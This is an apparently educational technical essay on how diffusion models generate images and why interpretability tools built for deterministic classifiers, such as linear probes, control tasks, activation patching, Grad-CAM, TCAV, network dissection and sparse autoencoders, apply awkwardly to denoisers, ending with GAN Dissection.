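# Probing the internal representations of diffusion models, compared with probing deterministic networks

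## How a diffusion model generates an image, and where its activations sit

A diffusion model generates images, or other data such as sound and video, by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The same neural network, the denoiser, runs at every step. It takes a noisy image and a number for how noisy that image is, and predicts the noise. The idea dates from 2015. It became a serious way to make images when Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a model whose small photographic images scored better than those of most image generators of the time.

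Researchers who want to know what a network computes look at its activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers produce between input and output. Their usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict a property, such as whether the picture contains a dog, from the activations alone. This method was developed on networks such as image classifiers, which produce one set of activations per image in a single pass. A diffusion model has no single set of activations per image, because its activations also depend on the amount of noise, on random draws made earlier in the run and usually on a text prompt.

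### Adding noise

Training begins by spoiling real images. The forward process mixes a clean image x_0 with Gaussian noise e, which is a separate draw from a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1 for every pixel value:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e

From the lowest timestep t to the highest, the image goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. The designer chooses a_t and s_t in advance so that a_t shrinks and s_t grows as t rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps, rescaled pixel values from 0–255 to between −1 and 1, and kept a_t² + s_t² = 1, so that the overall spread of values stays about the same. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly, without computing the earlier ones.

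Suppose a bright pixel has value 204, which becomes 0.6 after rescaling, and its noise draw is −1. At t = 100, the schedule of Ho and colleagues gives a_t = 0.947 and s_t = 0.321, so the noisy pixel is 0.947 × 0.6 − 0.321 = 0.247. That is 159 on the original scale, which is darker than before but still brighter than mid-gray. At t = 500, a_t = 0.280 and s_t = 0.960, and the same pixel and draw give −0.792, or 27, which is nearly black. By t = 1,000, a_t has fallen to about 0.006, so almost none of the original image remains.

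### Why the best prediction is an average

Each training step samples a real image, a random timestep and random noise, builds x_t from them, and feeds x_t and t to the denoiser. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the network's predicted noise, n_t.

Because training minimizes the squared difference, the best possible denoiser returns the average clean image given the noisy one. Many different clean images, each with its own noise draw, could have produced the same x_t, but the network has only one output for that input. If its guess for the clean image is g, the expected squared error is the spread of the possible clean images around their mean, plus the squared distance from g to that mean. Only the second part depends on g, and it is zero when g is the mean. The same argument holds for predicted noise, since with x_t fixed the noise and the clean image determine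 each other. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the general result and shows that this average also gives the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest.

For example, suppose a dataset consists of one pixel that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the observed noisy value x_t is 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the average clean value as tanh(a_t x_t / s_t²). At t = 100 this average is 0.99, because a value of 0.3 almost certainly came from +1. At t = 500 it is 0.09, which is not close to any pixel value in the dataset. It is near zero because +1 is only slightly more likely than −1.

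Real datasets behave the same way, with images in place of the two values. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) describes the ideal denoiser for a finite training set as an average over the training images, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy input. Trained networks still average, but they depart from this ideal, which is useful because a sampler built on the exact average would only reproduce the training images.

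### The clean estimate

Rearranging the forward formula turns predicted noise into a guess at the finished picture, the clean estimate:

c_t = (x_t − s_t n_t) / a_t

Some denoisers output the clean image directly, and others output a mixture of image and noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) describes a network whose training target shifts between image and noise as the noise level changes. In each case, similar algebra gives the clean estimate from the network's output, x_t and t.

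At high noise the estimate is blurred, mainly because it averages the many clean images that fit what little of the picture survives, and their mean has no sharp edges. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser's output exactly for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs, and found that it approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise increases. Most of the change from a generic blur to a particular image happens within a fairly narrow range of noise levels.

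A second problem is that the formula multiplies any error in the network's noise prediction by s_t / a_t. In the pixel example, the true noise was −1 and the correct clean value was 0.6. If the network predicts −0.9, the clean estimate is 0.57 at t = 100 but 0.26 at t = 500.

### One step of generation

Generation, the reverse process, starts from an image of pure Gaussian noise called the seed. Each step moves from timestep t to a lower timestep u. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step in a form that covers both main kinds of sampler:

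x_u = a_u c_t + √(s_u² − r²) n_t + r z

The first term is the clean estimate, scaled for the new noise level. The second term adds back some of the noise the network just predicted. The third adds fresh Gaussian noise z, and r sets how much. Together, the last two terms supply the right amount of noise for timestep u.

When r = 0, the sampler is deterministic and is called DDIM. A specific positive value of r gives DDPM, the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues. Both use the same trained network, so switching between them requires no retraining.

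The example pixel at t = 500 has x_t = −0.792, n_t = −0.9 and c_t = 0.26. If the next timestep is 400, as in a short run of ten steps, the schedule gives a_u = 0.442 and s_u = 0.897. Under DDIM the new value is 0.114 − 0.807, or about −0.69, every time. Under DDPM r is 0.722, so the predictable part is about −0.37, and fresh noise is added to it. A draw of +1 gives a new value of 0.36, and a draw of −1 gives −1.09. The denoiser then runs on the result to produce its next clean estimate.

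The estimate sharpens as the steps proceed. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), early steps usually set the global structure and later ones fill in detail. The original DDPM took 1,000 steps per image, while DDIM produced good images 10 to 50 times faster by skipping most of them.

### Same distribution, different paths

A sampler can drop the random term and still produce correct samples. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using the limit of infinitely small steps, where the stochastic sampler becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and the deterministic one becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE). The ODE pulls each noisy image along the score with half the strength that the SDE uses. The SDE's extra pull draws the images together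 and its fresh noise spreads them out again, and these two effects cancel exactly across the whole population of images. If the denoiser is exact, both samplers therefore produce the same distribution at every noise level, including the final one.

The two samplers are equivalent only at the level of populations. If a model draws cats and dogs in equal numbers, both samplers will return half cats and half dogs over many runs. However, a seed that yields a cat under the deterministic sampler will yield the same cat every time, whereas under the stochastic sampler it may yield a cat on one run and a dog on another. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) rely on this difference in *From Seeds to Semantics*. With DDIM, the model, schedule and seed together determine the image, but with DDPM they don't, because the sampler adds fresh noise. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based,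 and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) states the general point that the two equations share their distribution at each time but generally not their distribution over whole paths. Lu warns against swapping one for the other when the quantity under study depends on the path. A probe that predicts the final image from a state in mid-generation depends on the path, so its task differs between the two samplers.

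In practice, samplers take finite steps with a learned denoiser, so neither deterministic nor stochastic sampling matches the target distribution exactly. Fresh noise can correct errors from earlier steps, but adding and removing too much of it gradually removes detail. After Karras and colleagues improved the training, the deterministic sampler gave the best results on CIFAR-10, but some randomness still helped on the more varied ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

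### Inside the denoiser

Most diffusion models use one of two designs. The first, used by Ho and colleagues, is the U-Net, a network built mostly from convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. Its first half shrinks the image grid in stages while increasing the number of channels, the values stored at each position. At the narrowest point, the bottleneck, the grid is coarse and each position draws on a large part of the image. The second half enlarges the grid back to full size. Skip connections carry activations from the first half to the second at matching resolutions, so information can reach the output without passing through the bottleneck. If a probe fails to detect a property at the bottleneck, other layers may therefore still encode it.

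The newer design, the diffusion transformer, cuts the noisy input into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A stack of identical blocks then updates the tokens in sequence. In every block, attention layers let each token take in information from the others. The number of tokens and their width stay the same throughout, so the network has no bottleneck, and researchers identify a location by its block number instead. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give the usual sequence length for a modern high-resolution model as about 1,024 tokens.

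Both designs use one set of weights for all timesteps, so the network normally takes t as an input. Ho and colleagues encode t as a vector of sines and cosines, which layers throughout the network use to shift their activations. Transformers typically use the encoding of t to rescale and shift the activations in each block. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) discusses denoisers that work without t as an input. Their activations still depend on t, because the noisy image itself contains considerable evidence of its noise level.

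*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examines Stable Diffusion v1, an open text-to-image model in which a separate text encoder, CLIP, converts the prompt into vectors. The U-Net takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers, where each image position uses information from the words in the prompt. The transformer in Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes text and image tokens together, so the prompt influences the image tokens from the first block onward. A probe that detects "dog" in the activations of a text-conditioned model may therefore be detecting information from the prompt.

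Both versions of Stable Diffusion are latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than in its pixels. An encoder, trained beforehand as part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses each image into this smaller grid of numbers. In version 1, a 512 × 512 colour image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. The VAE's decoder converts the final latent into an image. For these models, x_0, x_t and the clean estimate in the formulas above are all latents, so a clean estimate has to be decoded before it can be viewed.

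Most text-to-image systems also use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. The sampler computes one noise prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then extrapolates from the second through the first:

n_t = n_empty + w (n_prompt − n_empty)

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. For example, if the predictions for a pixel are −0.9 with the prompt and −0.8 without it, w = 5 gives −1.3. Each prediction needs its own pass through the denoiser, so a guided step produces two sets of activations. Software often runs both passes as one batch, so a researcher who records activations has to track which half of the batch used the prompt. With w above 1, the guided value no longer estimates the average noise, so the clean estimate computed from it no longer estimates the average clean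 image.

### Counting the activations

An activation in a classifier needs only two labels, the layer and the input image. In a diffusion model it needs four:

h(layer, x_t, t, prompt)

Given those four, the denoiser is as deterministic as any classifier. The randomness comes in through x_t, which a researcher can obtain by adding noise to a real image or by stopping a generation partway. A partly generated x_t depends on the seed and, under a stochastic sampler, on all the noise drawn up to that point.

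Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 transformer blocks, and Yamamoto and colleagues ran it for 28 steps. At one set of activations per block per step, generating an image produces 24 × 28 = 672 sets, compared with 24 for a classifier of the same depth. Guidance doubles this to 1,344. The second-order sampler that Karras and colleagues recommend also increases the count, because it runs the denoiser twice in every step but the last. Over 28 steps, that makes 55 passes and 1,320 sets before guidance.

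Few studies use all of these sets of activations. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg came close for one type of layer. They trained a separate probe for each of 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 steps, or 240 probes for each property they tested. Yamamoto and colleagues used three blocks at three timesteps, which is nine of the 672 sets.

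## How the inside of a deterministic classifier is inspected

An image classifier takes an image x and returns one score, or logit, for each class. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between the image and the logits, each layer l produces an activation h_l(x) that depends only on x. Some tools for studying these networks only read the activations, while others change them or trace their effect on the output. Only the second group can show what the network relies on.

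### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer:

p = softmax(W h_l + b)

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts W and b on labelled images and leaves the network itself unchanged. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The researcher then scores the probe on images that were not used in training. A good score means that a linear rule can recover the property from this layer, at least for images like those in the test.

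The labels need not be the classes the network was trained to predict. A researcher can probe a dog-breed classifier for whether a photograph was taken indoors, if someone has labelled the photographs as indoor or outdoor.

In ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio placed probes on the input and after each of 16 blocks. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Part of this fall may come from the layers getting wider. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all image positions, so a probe receives 3 numbers at the input, 256 after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so width can't explain the whole fall.

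A probe measures how easy information is to read as well as whether it is there, so later layers can do better even though a layer can't add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. The pixels already determine whether a photograph shows a lion, but no linear rule on pixels finds lions reliably. Later layers can discard much of the information about the image and still make the class easier to read. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a convolutional layer's own input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. In seven of the nine ImageNet classifiers they tested, this share fell from nearly all of the variance in the first layer with filters larger than one position to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

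### Which layer, and how strong a probe

The early layers of an image network can have millions of values per image, and a probe with a weight for each value and class can take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the values, projecting them to fewer dimensions, or averaging over positions, as they did for ResNet-50. Each choice changes what the probe can detect. After averaging, for example, a probe can't detect whether a dog is on the left or the right of the image, even if the layer encodes its position clearly.

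Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe may miss a property that the network encodes in a more complicated way. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, can find more, but it can also learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer. If the layer loses no information about the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews both positions. Those who want to estimate the total information in a layer favour the strongest probe available, while those who want to know what the network has made easily accessible favour a simple one. The two groups are measuring different things, so calling a property "readable" has a definite meaning only when the type of probe is stated.

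### The untrained network as a baseline

Probes can do well even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained convolutional network for recognizing handwritten digits. Its layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, because random filters followed by a nonlinearity can make classes easier to separate. A probe accuracy of 98% on the same network after training would therefore be little evidence of what training had achieved.

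The usual remedy is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and report the difference. Spiridonov and colleagues did this with their reconstruction measure and found that the gain from training varied across architectures. Because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways, they also copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions in which the weights act tended to make the input easier to reconstruct, while copying the relative strengths of those directions made it harder. Directly comparing trained and random weights combines these opposing effects.

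### Control tasks and selectivity

Another check keeps the network but replaces the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

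Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the MLP also reaches 92.8% accuracy on an arbitrary assignment of labels, so its 97.3% on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. With a far smaller hidden layer, the MLP still reached 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

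Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which gives the probe a shortcut for guessing its part of speech. The probe was 96.3% accurate on an untrained version of the network, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing. But selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6, which suggests that probes on it depended more on word identity.

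*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still defines selectivity this way. Control tasks are harder to design outside language, however. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, because the same word recurs, and that their use for whole sentences is less clear. Photographs have the same problem. For an animal probe, one could randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each ImageNet class, so that all beagles count as "yes" and all tabby cats as "no". A probe that did well on this task would be memorizing classes.

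The random labels must follow a pattern that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to choose one. Its probes predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state into another run will succeed, and success is more common for states from early in the text. One control therefore gives all states at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict the label. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, so they were using information beyond position.

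If each example instead gets its own random label, no probe, however large, can beat chance on new examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on label sequences shuffled between inputs stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline on one task, while real probes reached almost 100%. This kind of control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't measure how much the probe can memorize.

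Even a well-designed control task doesn't completely isolate the probe's contribution to accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74% accuracy on random word tags, although other tests in the same paper suggested that it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since the activations may contain information that the control task needs. For example, they contain word identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This takes few bits when a simple rule can predict the labels from the activations, but many when the probe has to memorize them.

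### Readable does not mean used

All these controls test whether the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not whether the network uses it, that is, whether changing the information inside the network would change the output accordingly. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the probe's score is calculated without using the network's own predictions.

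Experiments suggest that models use some of the properties that probes can read from their activations, but may not use others. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they relied on. Removing a property that probes predicted well did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust activations that encode whether a subject is singular or plural, and the model got better at choosing matching verbs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

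### Activation patching

A researcher can test whether a network uses an activation by replacing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the destination, but overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same layer before the later layers run. If the output moves toward the source's output, the later layers use something in that activation.

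A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If copying an activation from the Louvre sentence into the Colosseum sentence makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching only detects what differs between the two inputs, so this experiment can't locate the parts that handle English grammar, because both sentences are in English.

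The direction of the swap also matters. If a correct answer needs both components A and B, copying A from a successful run into a failed one does nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying A from the failed run into the successful one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, copying the successful A fixes the failed run, but copying the failed A does no harm to the successful one. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a component. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from the successful run "denoising" and copying from the failed run "noising", but neither term refers to noise in images.

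*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way a researcher corrupts the input and measures the output could change how the results are interpreted. It also gave tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input put the model in states it would not normally reach.

### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and patching to the same network and got different results. The network was a vision transformer, which works on patch tokens as a diffusion transformer does. It also has an extra token, called CLS, that gathers information from the patches and is used to make the final prediction. They trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors on the test images.

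For patching, they paired an image containing two shapes with a copy from which they had removed one. Although the remaining shape was identical in both images, copying its token's middle-layer activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the network's answer from one to two, and the reverse swap changed it from two to one. In these same layers, linear probes only weakly recovered the total count from such tokens. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping the tokens no longer had any effect.

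The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing new information into the CLS token, which would overwrite whatever they had patched in.

The final-layer result for the shapes follows partly from the model's design. The prediction comes from the CLS token, so a shape's token can affect it only through a later attention layer, and there is none after the final layer. The middle-layer result is more surprising, and further tests suggest that the tokens there carry a rough count. When Huang and Chang moved one token from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the model's answer rose to two but never to three. The study covers one small model, simple synthetic images and 20 image pairs,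 so it doesn't establish how common such mismatches are. It does show that probing can lead researchers to the wrong layers, either by missing activations the network uses or by highlighting ones it doesn't.

### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Patching requires another run for every activation tested. Gradients are cheaper, because a single backward pass estimates how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of a class logit S_c with respect to the image, at the image x_0 under study:

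w = ∂S_c / ∂x, at x = x_0

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels. A slight change to a bright pixel would alter the logit a lot, but the map does not measure the effect of larger changes. If a dog's face has already pushed the score close to its maximum, the gradient at the face's pixels can be small even though covering the face would change the answer.

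Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let A_k be the grid of activations in channel k. The method averages the gradient over that grid to get a weight for the channel, and then adds up the weighted grids:

α_k = average over positions of ∂S_c / ∂A_k

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. The map is coarse, 14 × 14 for the VGG-16 classifier, but it locates objects better than plain gradients do. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from the maps, 56.5% were wrong, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified.

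Saliency maps can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on some specially designed tasks. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods in general, but a map that stays the same after the weights are randomized is still no evidence of what that network learned.

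### Concept activation vectors

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network's output is sensitive to, but not which concept in those parts matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient to measure sensitivity to a chosen concept. To test whether a classifier's zebra score depends on stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at layer l. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points toward the activations of the striped pictures.

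For each zebra picture x, the next step is to compute how the zebra logit changes when the activation moves slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇S_zebra(h_l(x)) · v

The TCAV score (TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which this is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If 80 of 100 pictures have a positive value, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so even very weak effects could produce this score. Any two sets of pictures also yield a vector, even if they have no concept in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

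Unlike a probe, TCAV measures an effect on the output. But v reflects whatever distinguishes the example pictures, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

### Network dissection and feature visualization

The tools so far begin with a property or a class. Others begin with a single channel and ask what it responds to. In network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed, the researcher runs the classifier on a large set of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, the method marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% for the whole dataset. It then compares this marked area with the outlined area for each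 concept:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A channel counts as a lamp detector if the result for lamps is above 0.04 and higher than for any other concept. This threshold is lenient, since the two areas may overlap by as little as 4% of their combined area, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

They also tested whether individual channels match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of channels do. Rotating a layer's activations mixes the channels but loses no information, so a linear probe can do just as well by rotating its weights to match. Yet after a random rotation of one layer, individual channels detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. A probe can therefore find properties spread over many channels, while dissection finds only those that line up with a single channel, so a layer can do well on the first test and badly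 on the second.

Feature visualization needs no labelled images. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the activation of a chosen neuron, channel or class logit. Without constraints, the result is usually high-frequency noise that activates the target. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes common fixes, such as penalizing fine-grained patterns or randomly shifting the image between steps. It also warns that one image may show only part of what a channel responds to, and gives the example of a channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

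The larger worry is that these synthetic images may activate a channel through a different path from real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared which units respond to each kind of image in ordinary networks, and found that the networks process the two kinds along largely different paths. A feature visualization shows something that can activate a channel, which may not be what activates it in normal use.

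### Sparse autoencoders

If one channel can respond to both foxes and cars, channels may be the wrong units to study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find better ones. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, or features:

z = ReLU(W_e (h − b))

h′ = W_d z + b

The encoder W_e computes a list z with one strength for each feature, and the decoder W_d adds the features back together to give h′, an approximation of h. The list z is longer than h, but most of its values should be zero. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard loss, which combines the squared error with a penalty on the total strength:

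L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The number λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. If a feature of unit length, at right angles to all the others, is present in h with strength a, then assigning it strength z adds (a − z)² + λz to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak features and understates strong ones. Newer versions such as TopK, described in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), keep a fixed number of the largest strengths instead.

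Training a sparse autoencoder requires only unlabelled activations, so it can find features that nobody thought to probe for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended the approach to image encoders and, briefly, to a diffusion model. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. But as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, a consistent set of images doesn't show that the feature affects the output. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by adding the feature to an activation or removing it.

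### What the classifier setting provides

These tools rely, to different degrees, on five features of the classifier setting:

| Tool | One pass per input | One activation per input and layer | Label belongs to the input | Scalar output | Stable distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Gradient saliency | yes | | | yes | |
| Grad-CAM | yes | yes | | yes | |
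| TCAV | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network dissection | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Feature visualization | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Activation patching | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | | | | | yes |

A classifier produces its output in a single run, so a gradient or a patch accounts for all the computation between the chosen layer and the output. If the network ran 28 times to produce one image, a patch in the first run would also change the inputs to the other 27.

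A deterministic classifier produces one activation per input at each layer, so each labelled photograph gives a probe exactly one training example per layer. In patching, it is also clear which saved activation should replace which. An SAE doesn't need a single activation per image, because it can learn from any large collection of activations, including several from the same image.

Probes, TCAV and network dissection all depend on labels that describe the input and are true before the classifier runs, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. When a diffusion model generates an image, by contrast, the activations come before the finished picture that a researcher would want to label.

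Gradient methods need a single number to differentiate, and a class logit is an obvious choice. Patching needs a number to compare between runs, and Huang and Chang used the difference between the logits for "two" and "one". A denoiser instead returns an array of predicted noise. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable quantity, so a researcher can still use it on a denoiser by choosing a quantity to differentiate, but the explanation then applies only to that choice. For feature visualization, the number can be the activation of an internal channel.

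Methods for inspecting a classifier work best when its activations have a stable distribution. Researchers derive a probe's weights, a dissection threshold or an SAE's dictionary from one set of activations and then apply it to others, which works if the new activations resemble the old ones. Patching has a similar requirement, because later layers may respond strangely to an activation unlike any they normally receive. Feature visualization assumes that the network treats a synthetic image much like a real one, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this assumption fails. A classifier's activations can also shift between real images, so a probe trained on daylight photographs may fail on night scenes. But they don't shift with a noise level, as a denoiser's do.

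### Deterministic and static

A deterministic classifier always gives the same activations for the same input. It is also static, meaning that it answers in one pass. Neither property implies the other. A classifier with dropout left on, which randomly switches off some units in each run, is static but not deterministic. Image generation with DDIM is deterministic but not static, since the denoiser runs many times and each run depends on the one before, while generation with DDPM is neither deterministic nor static.

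A single run of the denoiser on fixed inputs is deterministic and static, so a researcher can probe it, patch it or compute its gradients in the usual way. The results describe how the denoiser predicts the noise in that one noisy image. Linking them to the final image requires evidence about the remaining denoising steps.

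## Why these tools reached diffusion models late

A single run of a denoiser is no harder to probe than a single run of a classifier, so researchers could have started in 2020, when Ho and colleagues published their model, but most of the work came years later. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) still describes interpretability research on diffusion models as lagging "significantly behind" that on GANs. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an earlier type of image generator that turns a random vector into a finished image in one pass. It is trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.

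Huang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the many noise levels in a diffusion model, which complicate any analysis of its internals. They also say that researchers have paid little attention to its activations, and that most existing methods are designed for the grid-shaped activations of convolutional networks, which diffusion transformers lack. This last reason is weak, because each image token in a transformer comes from a known patch, so a researcher can arrange the tokens back into a grid. The features that Huang and colleagues found in a diffusion transformer do pick out small regions, such as an eagle's beak.

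*TIDE* introduces a way to train SAEs on diffusion transformers, and papers that introduce a tool tend to stress the need for it. But it cites several earlier SAE studies of diffusion models. The comparison with GANs is easier to check, because the best-known GAN study dates from 2018.

### What researchers could do with a GAN in 2018

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators for churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. It built on network dissection, which Bau had helped to develop for matching a classifier's channels, or units, to objects. Newly generated images had no hand-drawn object outlines, so a separate segmentation network drew them. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, whatever their colour, shape or viewpoint. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects,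 but many in layers 4 to 7 did. Units from layer 10 on matched materials, edges and colours.

A match doesn't show that a unit helps to produce the object, so the next step was to change the units. Ablation sets a group of units U to zero, and insertion sets them to a fixed value suited to the object. For trees, the average causal effect of U is

effect = (average tree area with U inserted) − (average tree area with U ablated)

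In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen, but tables and chairs only got smaller. When Bau and colleagues activated units for doors, doors of a suitable size and style appeared on buildings, but never in the sky or on trees. They also took about ten minutes to find 20 units that produced visible defects. Ablating these units cut the FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17.

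By 2018, GAN researchers had gone beyond reading properties from activations and were testing which activations the network used. Unlike a classifier, a GAN has no class score, and its images don't exist yet when the activations arise, so they can't be labeled beforehand. The segmentation network supplied the labels, and the area covered by trees served as the measurement in place of a class score.

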